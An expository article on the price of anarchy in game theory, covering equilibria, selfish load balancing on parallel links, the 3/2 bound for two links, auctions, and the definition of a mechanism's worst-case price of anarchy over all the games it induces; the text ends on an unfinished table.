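# The price of anarchy of a mechanism: worst-case loss over every game it can induce

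## Games, equilibria and the rules that generate them

The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses when its members each pursue their own interest, by comparing the worst stable outcome they can produce with the best outcome a central planner could arrange. The idea comes from computer science. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, the journal version of a 1999 conference paper, asked how much performance the internet loses because its users and service providers act selfishly, with no authority to manage the traffic. Researchers have since asked the same question about road networks, shared machines and auctions. They have also extended it from single games to the rules that generate them. An auction house, for example, uses the same rules with different bidders, which creates a different game each time, and it would like to know the worst loss over all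 those games.

### A game with a bad equilibrium

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff or cost for every player under every combination of strategies. Nash gave an early statement of this definition in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, where each player has a finite list of pure strategies and one choice from each list determines every player's payoff.

In the textbook *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) give an example with two internet users, A and B. Both run TCP, the protocol that makes a sender slow down when congestion builds up. Each can install a correct version or a defective one that never slows down. The table shows their delays in milliseconds, with A's first.

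| | B: correct | B: defective |
|---|---|---|
| **A: correct** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **A: defective** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

If B runs the correct version, A waits 1 ms with the correct version and 0 ms with the defective one. If B runs the defective version, A waits 4 ms with the correct version and 3 ms with the defective one. A therefore prefers the defective version whatever B does, and by symmetry so does B. Both end up waiting 3 ms, though each would wait only 1 ms if both ran the correct version.

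That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Write s for the whole combination, s₋ᵢ for everybody's strategies except player i's, and cᵢ for player i's cost. Then s is a Nash equilibrium if cᵢ(s) ≤ cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy s′ᵢ. Both users would gain if they switched together, but the theory in *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) assumes that players act independently and form no coalitions. Talking beforehand would not help, since each user would still do better by breaking an agreement to switch.

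Players may also randomise. A pure strategy is a single choice, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over choices, which the player judges by its expected cost. Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where at least one player would always do better by switching. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

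In the TCP game, a delay of 3 ms each is clearly worse than 1 ms each. Comparing (1, 1) with (4, 0) is harder, because one user gains and the other loses. One could compare the sums, but Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that multiplying one player's utilities by 1,000 leaves that player's preferences unchanged and can still change which outcome has the largest sum. The sum is therefore meaningful only if the units are. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, reply that in many applications they are, since the numbers are money or network delay. An analyst can then choose a social cost, typically the sum of the players' costs or the largest single cost. Mądry, Charab and Elguindy (2012), in *Lecture 7*, treat the sum as the canonical choice and mention the maximum as an alternative that reflects fairness. When players have payoffs instead of costs,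 the total is called the welfare.

The social optimum is the outcome with the lowest social cost, or the highest welfare, regardless of the players' incentives. In the TCP game it is (correct, correct) under either measure. The total delay there is 2 ms, compared with 6 ms at the equilibrium, so the price of anarchy of this one game is 6/2 = 3.

### A rule is not yet a game

The TCP example simply listed the delays, but in practice they often come from a system that someone designed without knowing who would use it. Shoham and Leyton-Brown therefore split a game into two parts, the setting and the mechanism. The setting contains the players, the possible outcomes, what each player may privately know, and how much each player values each outcome, but no actions. The mechanism consists of the actions open to each player and a map from their combined actions to an outcome. Together they define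 a game, called the induced game.

The order of events matters too. In *Coordination Mechanisms*, by Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati, the designer permanently fixes how each machine schedules its work before the job sizes appear.

Two simple mechanisms show the split. The first is a rule for sharing two identical machines. Each player owns one job and picks a machine for it, and the job's cost is the total load on that machine, including its own. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used this rule for traffic on parallel network links. They thought it realistic for a link that breaks traffic into packets and sends them in turn, so that a short message waits along with the long ones beside it. Their social cost is the load on the busier machine, or the expected value of that load if players randomise.

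When this rule is applied to two jobs of size 1, one equilibrium puts the jobs on different machines. Each job then has cost 1, and the social cost is 1, which is optimal. In another equilibrium, each player chooses a machine by tossing a fair coin. Whichever machine a player picks, the other job lands on it half the time, so the player's expected cost is 1.5 on either machine and neither player can gain by deviating. The jobs share a machine with probability ½, so the expected load on the busier machine is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5.

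The same rule produces a game with different players, equilibria and optima when the jobs change. With five jobs of sizes 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, a planner would put the two 3s on one machine and the three 2s on the other, for a social cost of 6. This assignment is also an equilibrium. Another equilibrium puts a 3 and two 2s on one machine (load 7) and a 3 and a 2 on the other (load 5). A size-2 job on the busier machine would still face a load of 7 after moving, and the size-3 job would face 8. It is also an equilibrium for each player to choose a machine by tossing a fair coin, in which case the expected load on the busier machine is 8.25.

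The optimum depends on the jobs and the machine speeds, and it does not change when the designer changes the rule. Christodoulou and colleagues let the designer slow a machine down to steer the players, but they still compute the optimum at the original speeds. Otherwise, slowing machines could worsen the optimum and make a bad rule look good by comparison.

The other mechanism is the first-price sealed-bid auction for a single item. Each bidder submits one bid at the same time, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. A bidder who values the item at v and wins with a bid of b has a payoff of v − b. Losers pay nothing and have a payoff of 0. Welfare here is the winner's value for the item, because it includes the seller's revenue, which cancels out the winner's payment.

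*Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Nisan, 2016) starts with an auction in which Alice values the item at 1, Bob values it at 2, and both know both values. Suppose both bid 1.50 and Bob wins ties. Alice could win only by paying more than the item is worth to her. Bob would lose the item by bidding less and waste money by bidding more. The same reasoning works for any common bid between 1 and 2. In all these equilibria Bob wins, and welfare is 2, the optimum. Mixed Nash equilibria of this game lead to the same kind of outcome.

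### Private values and Bayes–Nash equilibrium

Bidders seldom know each other's values, and then the reasoning that served Alice and Bob no longer works. Bob cannot work out his best bid against Alice's, because hers depends on a value he doesn't know. The usual solution is to treat the players' ignorance as uncertainty about which game they are in, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2008), in *Uncertainty About Payoffs*, express as a probability distribution over possible games. Each bidder knows their own value and the distributions from which the others' values are drawn. A strategy is then a function that assigns a bid to every value the bidder might have. A Bayes–Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each bidder, in which no bidder, whatever their value, could get a higher expected payoff from a different bid, averaging over the others' values. Assuming that everybody knows the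 distributions is a strong assumption. It also makes the distributions part of the game's definition, so the same auction with different beliefs is a different game.

Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2017), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, work out two such games. In one, two bidders have values drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids half their value. If your rival does so and you bid b, with b at most ½, you win when half the rival's value is below b, which has probability 2b. If your value is v, your expected payoff is therefore 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2. Because both bidders shade their bids by the same proportion, the one with the higher value always wins, and expected welfare is ⅔, the optimum.

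In the other game one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other's between 0 and 2. This small change makes the equilibrium inefficient. The weaker bidder faces stiffer competition and bids more aggressively, while the stronger bidder shades more. Both bid somewhere between 0 and ⅔. By the equilibrium formulas, a weaker bidder with a value of 0.9 bids about 0.55 and a stronger bidder with a value of 1.2 bids only about 0.49, so the item goes to the bidder who values it less. Such errors are infrequent and mostly small. Averaged over all values, equilibrium welfare is about 1.06 against an optimum of about 1.08, a loss of just under 2%.

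### Coarse correlated equilibrium

No known method finds a Nash equilibrium quickly in every game, and people or programs that learn by trial and error may never reach one. A coarse correlated equilibrium meets a weaker condition. It is a probability distribution over joint play, from which a coordinator could draw a combination of strategies and privately recommend to each player their part. The condition is that no player gains, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies it, and so do many other patterns of play. Roughgarden explains that this broader set matters because simple learning procedures are enough to reach it. If people play a game many times and each ends up with no regret, meaning that no single fixed strategy would have served them better over the whole run, the frequencies of their joint play form a coarse correlated equilibrium.

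Feldman and colleagues give a concrete one for Alice and Bob, with known values 1 and 2. In each row below, either the winner's bid is very slightly higher or the bids tie and Bob wins.

| Probability | Both bid about | Winner | Winner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | Alice | 1 |
| 2% | 0.1 | Alice | 0.9 |
| 3% | 0.5 | Bob | 1.5 |
| 11% | 0.8 | Bob | 1.2 |
| 19% | 0.9 | Bob | 1.1 |
| 63% | 1 | Bob | 1 |

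Alice's average payoff is 0.038. Her best fixed bid is just over 0.9, which wins 37% of the time at a profit of 0.1, for an average of 0.037. Bob averages 1.016, and always bidding 1 would give him 1. Neither gains by switching to a fixed bid, yet Alice wins 4% of the time, so expected welfare is 1.96 instead of 2.

This arrangement would fail if the players could react to each recommendation. If Alice were told to bid just under 0.5, she could infer that Bob was about to bid 0.5, and she would bid slightly higher. A distribution in which no player gains by reacting this way is a correlated equilibrium, not just a coarse one. Feldman and colleagues prove that the lower-value bidder never wins in a correlated equilibrium of this auction.

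### Two older worst-case ratios

Computer scientists already judged heuristics by dividing a worst result by the best possible one. Splitting jobs as evenly as possible between two machines, for example, is an NP-complete problem, so no known exact method is fast on every input, and people use quick heuristics instead. The approximation ratio of a heuristic for this problem is the worst ratio, over all inputs, of the largest load it produces to the smallest possible largest load. One heuristic takes the jobs from largest to smallest and puts each on the machine with the least load so far. R. L. Graham showed in the 1960s that its approximation ratio for m machines is 4/3 − 1/(3m), which is 7/6 for two machines. Five jobs of sizes 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 attain this ratio. The heuristic puts the 3s on separate machines, adds a 2 to each, and then adds the last 2 to one of them, for a largest load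 of 7. Putting both 3s on one machine and the three 2s on the other gives a largest load of 6.

The competitive ratio measures how much an online algorithm loses by assigning each job as it arrives, without knowing which jobs come next. It is the worst ratio, over all job sequences, between the algorithm's cost and the cost of a planner who knew the whole sequence. Suppose there are two machines, the cost is the load on the busier one, and two jobs of size 1 arrive. If the algorithm puts both on the same machine and no more jobs arrive, its cost is 2 where 1 was possible. If it separates them and a job of size 2 arrives next, its cost is 3 where 2 was possible. So no deterministic online algorithm for two machines can guarantee a ratio below 3/2.

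Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou added lack of coordination to this list. Their planner knows every job and has unlimited computing power, and lacks only control over the players. Christodoulou and colleagues later drew the full parallel with online algorithms. The mechanism corresponds to the algorithm, and the loads, which an adversary may choose after seeing the mechanism, correspond to the input.

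## The price of anarchy of one game

When Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou posed their question in 1999, they had in mind not only a pair of shared machines but also a network in which each link has its own curve relating traffic to delay. Several agents send traffic between the same two points, each along whatever path keeps its own delay low. The question is how far the total delay at an equilibrium can be from the smallest possible total delay. Korilis, Lazar and Orda had already found equilibria more than 20% worse than the optimum in numerical experiments, but such experiments cannot rule out much larger losses.

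To get a general bound, they reduced the network to m parallel links. With two links, this is the machine-sharing rule again, with agents in place of jobs. Agent i sends its whole load wᵢ over one link, and each link's delay is its total load. They conceded that this simplifies real networks, where heavy traffic also causes more losses and delay does not rise linearly.

Social cost is again the expected load on the busiest link. Call it cost, and let opt be the smallest possible largest load when a planner assigns every agent to a link. For a given list of loads, the price of anarchy is

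R = max cost / opt,

where the maximum runs over all Nash equilibria of that game.

The expected maximum load can be much larger than the maximum expected load, and most of the loss in this model comes from that gap. In the coin-tossing equilibrium with two loads of 1, each link has an expected load of 1, as in the optimum, but the busier link carries 1.5 on average.

### Why the worst equilibrium

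Earlier researchers had compared the best equilibrium with the optimum. Their aim, as Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou describe it, was to reach or approach the optimum "by implicit acts of coordination". The best equilibrium is the right benchmark if somebody can steer the agents towards it, but Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou wanted to know the loss when nobody does. In their model, the number of equilibria generally grows exponentially with the number of agents and links, and uncoordinated agents have no particular reason to end up at a good one.

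The choice of equilibrium matters even with two agents of load 1. At the best equilibrium they use different links and the ratio is 1, so selfishness appears to cause no loss, but at the worst equilibrium the ratio is 3/2. Later authors named the best-case ratio the price of stability.

Agents with no coordination may not reach an equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou granted that reaching one is "not trivial" and defended the Nash equilibrium only as an indicator of how noncooperative agents behave.

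Economists had long known that selfish behaviour can be inefficient, but they had not studied this ratio systematically. Robinson (2004), in *The Price of Anarchy*, asked several researchers why. Éva Tardos, a computer scientist, thought that economists lost interest once they knew an outcome was not optimal. Papadimitriou said that economists study markets, where nobody can impose the social optimum, whereas computer scientists come from engineered systems, where central control is normal. Computer scientists were also used to worst-case ratios from their work on heuristics and online algorithms. A ratio is also convenient because it does not change with the units or the scale, so two agents with loads of 50 lose the same proportion as two agents with loads of 1.

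### From "coordination ratio" to "price of anarchy"

The 1999 paper calls R the coordination ratio. Papadimitriou introduced the name "price of anarchy" in 2001, in *Algorithms, Games, and the Internet*. Both names were used for some years, and Mavronicolas and Spirakis (2007), in *The Price of Selfish Routing*, still state their results as bounds on the coordination ratio. By the time the journal version of *Worst-case Equilibria* came out in 2009, the old term had faded from the literature, and Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou replaced it, explaining the change in a footnote.

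### Two agents and two links

Suppose two agents with loads w₁ ≥ w₂ share two identical links, and agent 2 picks link 1 with probability p. Agent 1 then expects a delay of w₁ + p·w₂ on link 1 and w₁ + (1 − p)·w₂ on link 2. It randomises only if these are equal, which requires p = ½. By the same calculation, agent 2 randomises only if agent 1 picks each link with probability ½. The game therefore has three equilibria: two in which the agents take different links, and one in which both pick each link with probability ½.

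If both toss coins, they land on the same link half the time, and that link carries w₁ + w₂. Otherwise the busier link carries w₁. The expected maximum is therefore w₁ + w₂/2. A planner would separate the agents, so opt is w₁, and the price of anarchy is

(w₁ + w₂/2) / w₁ = 1 + w₂/(2w₁).

| Loads | Expected maximum at the worst equilibrium | Optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 3/2 |
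| 3 and 2 | 4 | 3 | 4/3 |
| 3 and 1 | 3.5 | 3 | 7/6 |
| 100 and 1 | 100.5 | 100 | 1.005 |

The loss is largest when the agents are equal and nearly disappears when one is much larger than the other, because a small load adds little to a link that is already busy.

This result depends on how one measures social cost. With loads 3 and 1, the small agent expects a delay of 1 + 3/2 = 2.5 at the coin-tossing equilibrium, compared with 1 when it has a link to itself. The ratio of 7/6 barely reflects this increase, because the maximum measures only the load on the busiest link, regardless of who is waiting there. If social cost were the sum of the two agents' delays, it would be (w₁ + w₂/2) + (w₂ + w₁/2) = 1.5(w₁ + w₂) at the equilibrium and w₁ + w₂ at the optimum, so the price of anarchy would be 3/2 for every pair of loads.

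### Why two links never lose more than half

With many agents, the expected maximum becomes a long sum over every possible assignment of the loads. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou saw no way to bound it directly, so they worked with pairs of agents. Let W be the total load.

They begin with what one agent can expect. At equilibrium an agent uses only the links where its expected delay is smallest, so its delay cᵢ is at most the average of what it would expect on the two links. It meets its own load wᵢ on either link. The other agents' expected loads on the two links add up to W − wᵢ, so on average it meets half of that as well. Hence

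cᵢ ≤ wᵢ + (W − wᵢ)/2.

Now let the collision probability tᵢₖ be the chance that agents i and k land on the same link. Agent i's expected delay is its own load plus every other load weighted by the chance of meeting it, or cᵢ = wᵢ + Σ tᵢₖwₖ, where the sum runs over all k other than i. Together with the bound on cᵢ, this gives

Σ tᵢₖwₖ ≤ (W − wᵢ)/2.

The other ingredient is the contribution probability qᵢ, the chance that agent i lands on the busiest link. (If the links tie, count link 1 as the busiest.) The load on the busiest link is the sum of the loads that landed there, so cost = Σ qₖwₖ over all agents. Two agents can both be on the busiest link only if they are on the same link. The chance that at least one of them is there cannot exceed 1, and the chance that both are there cannot exceed tᵢₖ, so

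qᵢ + qₖ ≤ 1 + tᵢₖ.

Fix an agent i, multiply this inequality by wₖ, and add it up over all the other agents. The right-hand side comes to at most (W − wᵢ) + (W − wᵢ)/2, which is 3/2 of W − wᵢ. Move the qᵢ terms to the right and add agent i's own contribution qᵢwᵢ to both sides, and the result is

cost ≤ (3/2 − qᵢ)·W + (2qᵢ − 3/2)·wᵢ.

No planner can do better than an even split, so W ≤ 2·opt. Every load has to go somewhere, so wᵢ ≤ opt. If some agent has qᵢ ≥ ¾, both brackets are at least zero for that agent, and substituting these limits gives

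cost ≤ (3 − 2qᵢ + 2qᵢ − 3/2)·opt = 3/2·opt.

If every qᵢ is below ¾, then cost = Σ qₖwₖ ≤ ¾W ≤ 3/2·opt. In either case the ratio is at most 3/2, for any number of agents and any loads.

With loads of 3 and 1, the inequality is loose only in the final substitution. The larger agent is always on the busiest link, so q₁ = 1, and the bound before that substitution is ½·4 + ½·3 = 3.5, which is exactly the true cost. The substitution then replaces W = 4 with 2·opt = 6. A game can therefore reach 3/2 only if its loads can be split evenly between the links. Even with such loads, the ratio may be lower. For example, loads of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 split into 6 and 6, but when all five agents toss coins the ratio is 8.25/6 = 1.375.

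The upper bound is lower if agents cannot randomise. Consider a pure equilibrium on m identical links in which the busiest link has load L. If that link holds a single agent, the outcome is optimal. Otherwise the smallest agent on it has load at most L/2, and that agent stays only if every other link carries at least L/2. The total load is then at least L + (m − 1)·L/2, so opt is at least (m + 1)·L/(2m), and the ratio is at most 2m/(m + 1). For two links the bound is 4/3. Loads of 2, 2, 1 and 1 reach it when the 2s share one link and the 1s share the other. The busier link then carries 4 where 3 was possible, and an agent with load 2 would still face 4 if it moved.

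*Why Study the Price of Anarchy?* (Communications of the ACM, 2012), written when *Worst-case Equilibria* shared that year's Gödel Prize, wrongly describes the original comparison as one between pure equilibria and the optimum. The bound of 3/2 is for equilibria in which agents may randomise.

### More than two links

On m links, the averaging argument gives cᵢ ≤ wᵢ + (W − wᵢ)/m, which is at most 2 − 1/m times the optimum. So for any number of links, each agent's expected delay is less than twice the delay on the planner's busiest link.

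The result is different when the social cost is the expected maximum load. Suppose m agents, each with load 1, choose among m links with equal probability. This is an equilibrium because each agent expects the same load from the others on every link. The optimum is 1, with each agent on its own link. The social cost of the equilibrium is the expected number of balls in the fullest bin when m balls are thrown at random into m bins, a classical problem in probability.

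| Links and agents | One agent's expected delay | Expected load on the busiest link |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 2.13 |
| 100 | 1.99 | about 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | about 9 |

The probability that a particular bin receives k balls is 1/k!, to within a constant factor. With m bins, some bin is likely to hold k balls as long as k! is not much larger than m. Because factorials grow so fast, the largest such k grows slowly, in proportion to log m / log log m, but without limit. So no constant bounds the price of anarchy for every number of links.

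The best upper bound Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou could prove was 3 + √(4m ln m). For 100 links this bound is about 46, while the ratio in the balls-into-bins game is about 4. They conjectured that the balls-into-bins ratio was the price of anarchy for every m, as they had proved for m = 2.

Two groups soon showed, independently, that the conjectured growth rate is correct. Koutsoupias, Mavronicolas and Spirakis, in *Approximate Equilibria and Ball Fusion*, treat agents as balls of different weights and links as bins. They fuse the two lightest balls into one, choosing its probabilities so that the expected weight in every bin stays the same. The two weights then always land together, so the expected maximum stays the same or rises. They repeat this until the remaining balls are all within a factor of 2 of each other in weight, and then make them all equally heavy, which at most doubles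 the maximum. Standard estimates for identical balls complete the proof. The result holds even outside equilibrium, as long as agents choose independently and the expected load on each link is at most a constant multiple of opt.

Czumaj and Vöcking (2002), in *Tight bounds for worst-case equilibria*, gave a shorter proof of the same bound for identical links and also settled the harder case of links with different speeds.

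### Links of unequal speed

Two links have speeds s₁ ≤ s₂, and the delay on a link is its load divided by its speed. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou consider two agents with loads s₂ and s₁. If a planner puts the larger load on the faster link, both delays are 1. The agents also have an equilibrium in which they randomise, with an expected maximum delay of 1 + s₂/(s₁ + s₂). This delay is 3/2 at equal speeds and rises with s₂/s₁ until that ratio reaches the golden ratio φ = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618, where the price of anarchy is also φ.

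At that point the loss no longer depends on randomness. Let the speeds be 1 and φ, and suppose the agents are on the wrong links, with load φ on the slow one and load 1 on the fast one. The large agent waits φ. If it joined the small agent on the fast link, it would wait (φ + 1)/φ, which equals φ because φ² = φ + 1, so it gains nothing by moving. The small agent would wait far longer on the slow link. If the fast link were slightly faster, the large agent would move, and this arrangement would no longer be an equilibrium.

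Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou remark that the price of anarchy is 1 when s₂/s₁ exceeds φ. This is true of their two agents, but the price of anarchy can exceed 1 with other loads on the same links. Suppose the speeds are 1 and 2 and the loads are 5, 3 and 1. A planner puts the 3 on the slow link and the others on the fast one, for a delay of 3 on both. In one equilibrium, the 5 and the 3 share the fast link, with a delay of 4, and the 1 is on the slow link. Moving the 3 to the slow link would leave its delay at 4, and moving the 5 there would raise its delay to 6. The price of anarchy of this game is therefore at least 4/3.

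As Milosavljevic (2004) points out in *Bounds on the Price of Anarchy in the KP Model*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou did not prove a matching upper bound for two links of unequal speed. In 1999 they expected their method to extend to this case. *Price of Anarchy of Multi-Stage Machine Scheduling Games* (2025) nevertheless lists φ as the established value for two such links and credits it to them.

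With many links of different speeds, even pure equilibria can be arbitrarily bad. Czumaj and Vöcking's lower bound rests on a construction that Milosavljevic retraces, in which a few fast links attract too many agents. A version with 16 links looks like this:

| Link speed | Number of links | Agents on each link | Load of each agent | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
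| 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | – | 0 |

An agent on the fastest link waits 3. If it moved to a link of speed 4, it would wait (8 + 8)/4 = 4, and on a slower link it would wait even longer. The other agents have no reason to move either. A planner could move every agent down one row, so that each had its own link and waited 2. The price of anarchy is therefore at least 3/2. Adding faster rows on top makes the worst delay arbitrarily long while the planner's stays at 2 or less, but the number of links grows factorially. A ratio of 5 by this method requires nearly ten million links.

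If the agents also randomise a little, unlucky collisions like those in the balls-into-bins game add to this crowding. *Nash Equilibria, the Price of Anarchy and the Fully Mixed Nash Equilibrium Conjecture* (Gairing, Lücking and colleagues, 2005) collects the results for m links. Apart from the exact formula, the entries are growth rates, correct up to a constant factor.

| | Pure equilibria | Equilibria with randomisation |
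|---|---|---|
| Identical links | 2 − 2/(m + 1) | log m / log log m |
| Links of different speeds | log m / log log m | log m / log log log m |

### One list of loads or all of them

The ratio R is defined for one game. With loads 3 and 1 on two identical links, R is 7/6, and 3/2 is only an upper bound. When people, including Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, say that the price of anarchy of two identical links is 3/2, they are describing infinitely many games, one for every list of loads that agents might bring to the links. The upper bound holds for all of those games, and the lower bound comes from the game with loads 1 and 1.

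The notation often stays the same when the ratio is extended from one game to a class of games, so the change is easy to miss. For example, *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) defines the ratio for a single game G and then quotes upper bounds for whole classes of games. Other authors include the maximum over games in the definition. Mavronicolas and Spirakis take the largest ratio over all equilibria and all lists of loads. They attribute that definition to the 1999 paper, but the formula written there has a maximum over equilibria only.

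Robinson describes a lunchtime talk at Berkeley in the autumn of 1999 about a road network devised by the engineer Dietrich Braess, in which a new road raises every driver's travel time from 1.5 to 2. Papadimitriou observed that the ratio in this example was 4/3 and asked whether one could bound the loss for all such networks. Tardos was in the room, and within months she and Roughgarden had proved that 4/3 is the largest possible ratio for any network whose delays are linear in traffic.

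The price of anarchy of one game can be harder to find than an upper bound for every game the mechanism can induce. Computing opt exactly is NP-complete, and *Price of Anarchy of Multi-Stage Machine Scheduling Games* notes that finding the worst equilibrium is NP-hard as well. An analyst can't always avoid that search by looking only at the fully mixed equilibrium, in which every agent uses every link with positive probability. Collisions are likely in such an equilibrium, and Gairing and others conjectured that whenever one exists, it is the worst in its game. *On the structure and complexity of worst-case equilibria* (2007) refuted the conjecture with games on identical links where the worst equilibrium is far worse than the fully mixed one. The gap can be as large as the price of anarchy over all loads, up to a constant factor.

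The 3/2 ceiling needs none of this work, because its proof uses only W ≤ 2·opt and wᵢ ≤ opt, which hold for any loads. But it doesn't give the worst loss in each particular game. Gairing and colleagues write that the price of anarchy determines the worst equilibrium only for "worst-case instances". Someone who runs two identical links can rely on 3/2 before knowing who will use them, but would have to look at the actual loads to learn whether a tighter bound holds. With loads of 3 and 1, for instance, the loss is at most a sixth.

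## The price of anarchy of a mechanism

The ceiling of 3/2 for two identical links belongs to the rule by which the links serve traffic, not to any one list of loads. Christodoulou and colleagues gave this kind of number a formal definition, first in a 2004 conference paper and later in a journal version. Their designer cannot charge the players money, but can delay jobs on a machine or serve some before others. The designer's choice is a coordination mechanism c, and its price of anarchy is

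PA(c) = sup over w, sup over E ∈ Ne(w; c), of sc(w; c; E) / opt(w).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | The mechanism: one cost function per machine, which turns the loads on that machine into a cost for each player there |
| w | The list of the players' loads |
| Ne(w; c) | The Nash equilibria, randomised ones included, of the game that c and w form together |
| sc(w; c; E) | The social cost at equilibrium E, which is the highest cost that any player bears |
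| opt(w) | The lowest social cost that a planner could reach with loads w under any mechanism |

The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that no ratio in the collection exceeds, and it equals the maximum when there is one. The inner supremum is over all equilibria with the loads fixed, so it is the price of anarchy of a single game. The outer supremum is over all lists of loads.

The loads do not appear on the left-hand side because the designer must choose c before seeing them. A designer who saw the loads first could fit a rule to them, which would usually make the worst case smaller. Christodoulou and colleagues fix the number of players, n, and leave open what happens when it varies. They also require each machine's cost function to depend only on the loads on that machine, because otherwise a central authority could easily enforce an optimal assignment and there would be no game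 to study.

In full, their parallel with online algorithms is:

| Selfish players | Online algorithms |
|---|---|
| Coordination model | Online problem |
| Coordination mechanism | Online algorithm |
| Price of anarchy | Competitive ratio |

A coordination model lists the players, their strategies, the machines, and the cost functions from which the designer may choose. The model's price of anarchy is the smallest that any of its mechanisms achieves, just as an online problem has a best possible competitive ratio.

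The parallel fails if an adversary has nothing left to choose. In another of their models, the players have no loads, and the designer knows how many players there are and which network they use. The mechanism can then induce only one game, so its price of anarchy is the price of anarchy of that game.

### Why the definition uses a ratio

Christodoulou and colleagues argue that a designer cannot, in general, minimise the cost of the worst equilibrium directly, because no single mechanism does so in every game, just as no online algorithm has the lowest cost on every input.

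Rules for sharing the cost of a network show the difficulty. Suppose players need connections and share the cost of the links they use. Under an equal split, everyone on a link pays an equal share of its cost. Under a priority rule, the player on the link who comes first in a fixed order pays the full cost.

In game A, ten players want to connect the same two points, using either a link that costs 10 or one that costs 1.1. Roughgarden and Tardos use a network of this kind to show how bad it can be to split a link's cost equally among its users. If all ten players use the expensive link, each pays 1. A player who moved alone to the cheap link would pay 1.1, so nobody moves, and the total cost is 10. Under the priority rule, the first player has to pay for a whole link and picks the cheap one, and the other nine join it for free.

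In game B, two players can share a line that costs 4 or build private lines, which would cost the first player 3 and the second 5. With an equal split, the second player always uses the shared line, because even its full cost is less than 5. The first player therefore joins, paying 2 instead of 3. But if the priority rule gives the first player top priority, that player builds a private line for 3 rather than pay 4, and the second player pays for the whole shared line.

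| | Equal split, worst equilibrium | Priority rule, worst equilibrium | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Game B | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Neither rule is cheaper in both games. A designer who knew the players of game B could reverse the order, but the order has to be set before the players arrive. Comparing the rules by their largest costs, 10 and 7, would not help much, because if all of game B's prices were a hundred times higher, the comparison would depend on game B alone. The ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost does not change with scale. The equal split has ratios of about 9.1 and 1, and the priority rule has ratios of 1 and 1.75, so the priority rule has the smaller worst-case loss on these two games.

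### The same step in auctions, bandwidth and control

Researchers have also extended the price of anarchy from one game to all the games a rule induces for other kinds of mechanism, such as auctions. Roughgarden and colleagues define the price of anarchy of an auction for one distribution of the bidders' values, then define it for an "auction format", such as the first-price auction, as the worst value over every number of bidders and every distribution. They write the ratio as a share of the optimal welfare, which is the inverse of the convention here. Under the convention here, the ratio is about 1.02 for the two bidders with values uniform on 0 to 1 and 0 to 2. For the first-price format as a whole, they prove that welfare is at least about 63% of the optimum, so the price of anarchy is at most about 1.58.

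The ratio divides expected optimal welfare by expected welfare, so it gives more weight to cases with more at stake. Suppose only one bidder has any use for an item, which is worth 100 to that bidder half the time and 1 the other half. If the auction gives the item to that bidder when it is worth 100 and to someone else when it is worth 1, expected welfare is 50 and the optimum is 50.5. The ratio is 1.01, although the auction makes the wrong decision half the time.

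Caragiannis and Voudouris (2017), in *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users*, study rules for dividing a resource such as bandwidth. Each user submits a number, and the mechanism uses one function to turn these numbers into shares and another to turn them into payments. Caragiannis and Voudouris define the ratio for each induced game, and the mechanism's price of anarchy is the supremum of this ratio over all the games it induces. Because the users have budgets, efficiency is measured by liquid welfare, which caps each user's value at that user's budget.

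The distinction between a supremum and a maximum matters for a well-known mechanism of this type, named after Frank Kelly. Each user receives a share of the resource equal to their share of the total bids, and pays their bid. Without budgets, a user who values the resource at v per unit and receives a share x has no reason to change their bid when v(1 − x) equals the sum of the bids. Roughgarden and Tardos apply this condition to n users, one of whom values the resource at 2 per unit and the rest at 1. The optimum gives everything to the first user, and its welfare is 2. At equilibrium that user gets only n/(2n − 1) of the resource, and the price of anarchy is 2(2n − 1)/(3n − 1).

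| Number of users | Share of the first user | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 1.200 |
| 10 | 0.526 | 1.310 |
| 100 | 0.503 | 1.331 |

As the number of users grows, the ratio approaches 4/3 but never reaches it. Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that no game induced by the Kelly mechanism has a ratio above 4/3, so the mechanism's price of anarchy is 4/3.

Engineers face a related problem when they program vehicles or satellites to make their own decisions. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021), in *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions*, let the designer write each agent's payoff function. Their mechanism assigns each resource a payoff that depends on how many agents choose it. They define a ratio for one game and take its worst value over all the games the mechanism induces. Unlike in an auction, the players' preferences are part of the mechanism, and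 the setting consists of the agents, their available actions and the value of the resources to the system.

Chen, Roughgarden and Valiant treat cost-sharing rules like the equal split this way in *Designing Network Protocols for Good Equilibria*. The setting is a network, its link prices and the points each player wants to connect.

| Source | Fixed in advance | Varies |
|---|---|---|
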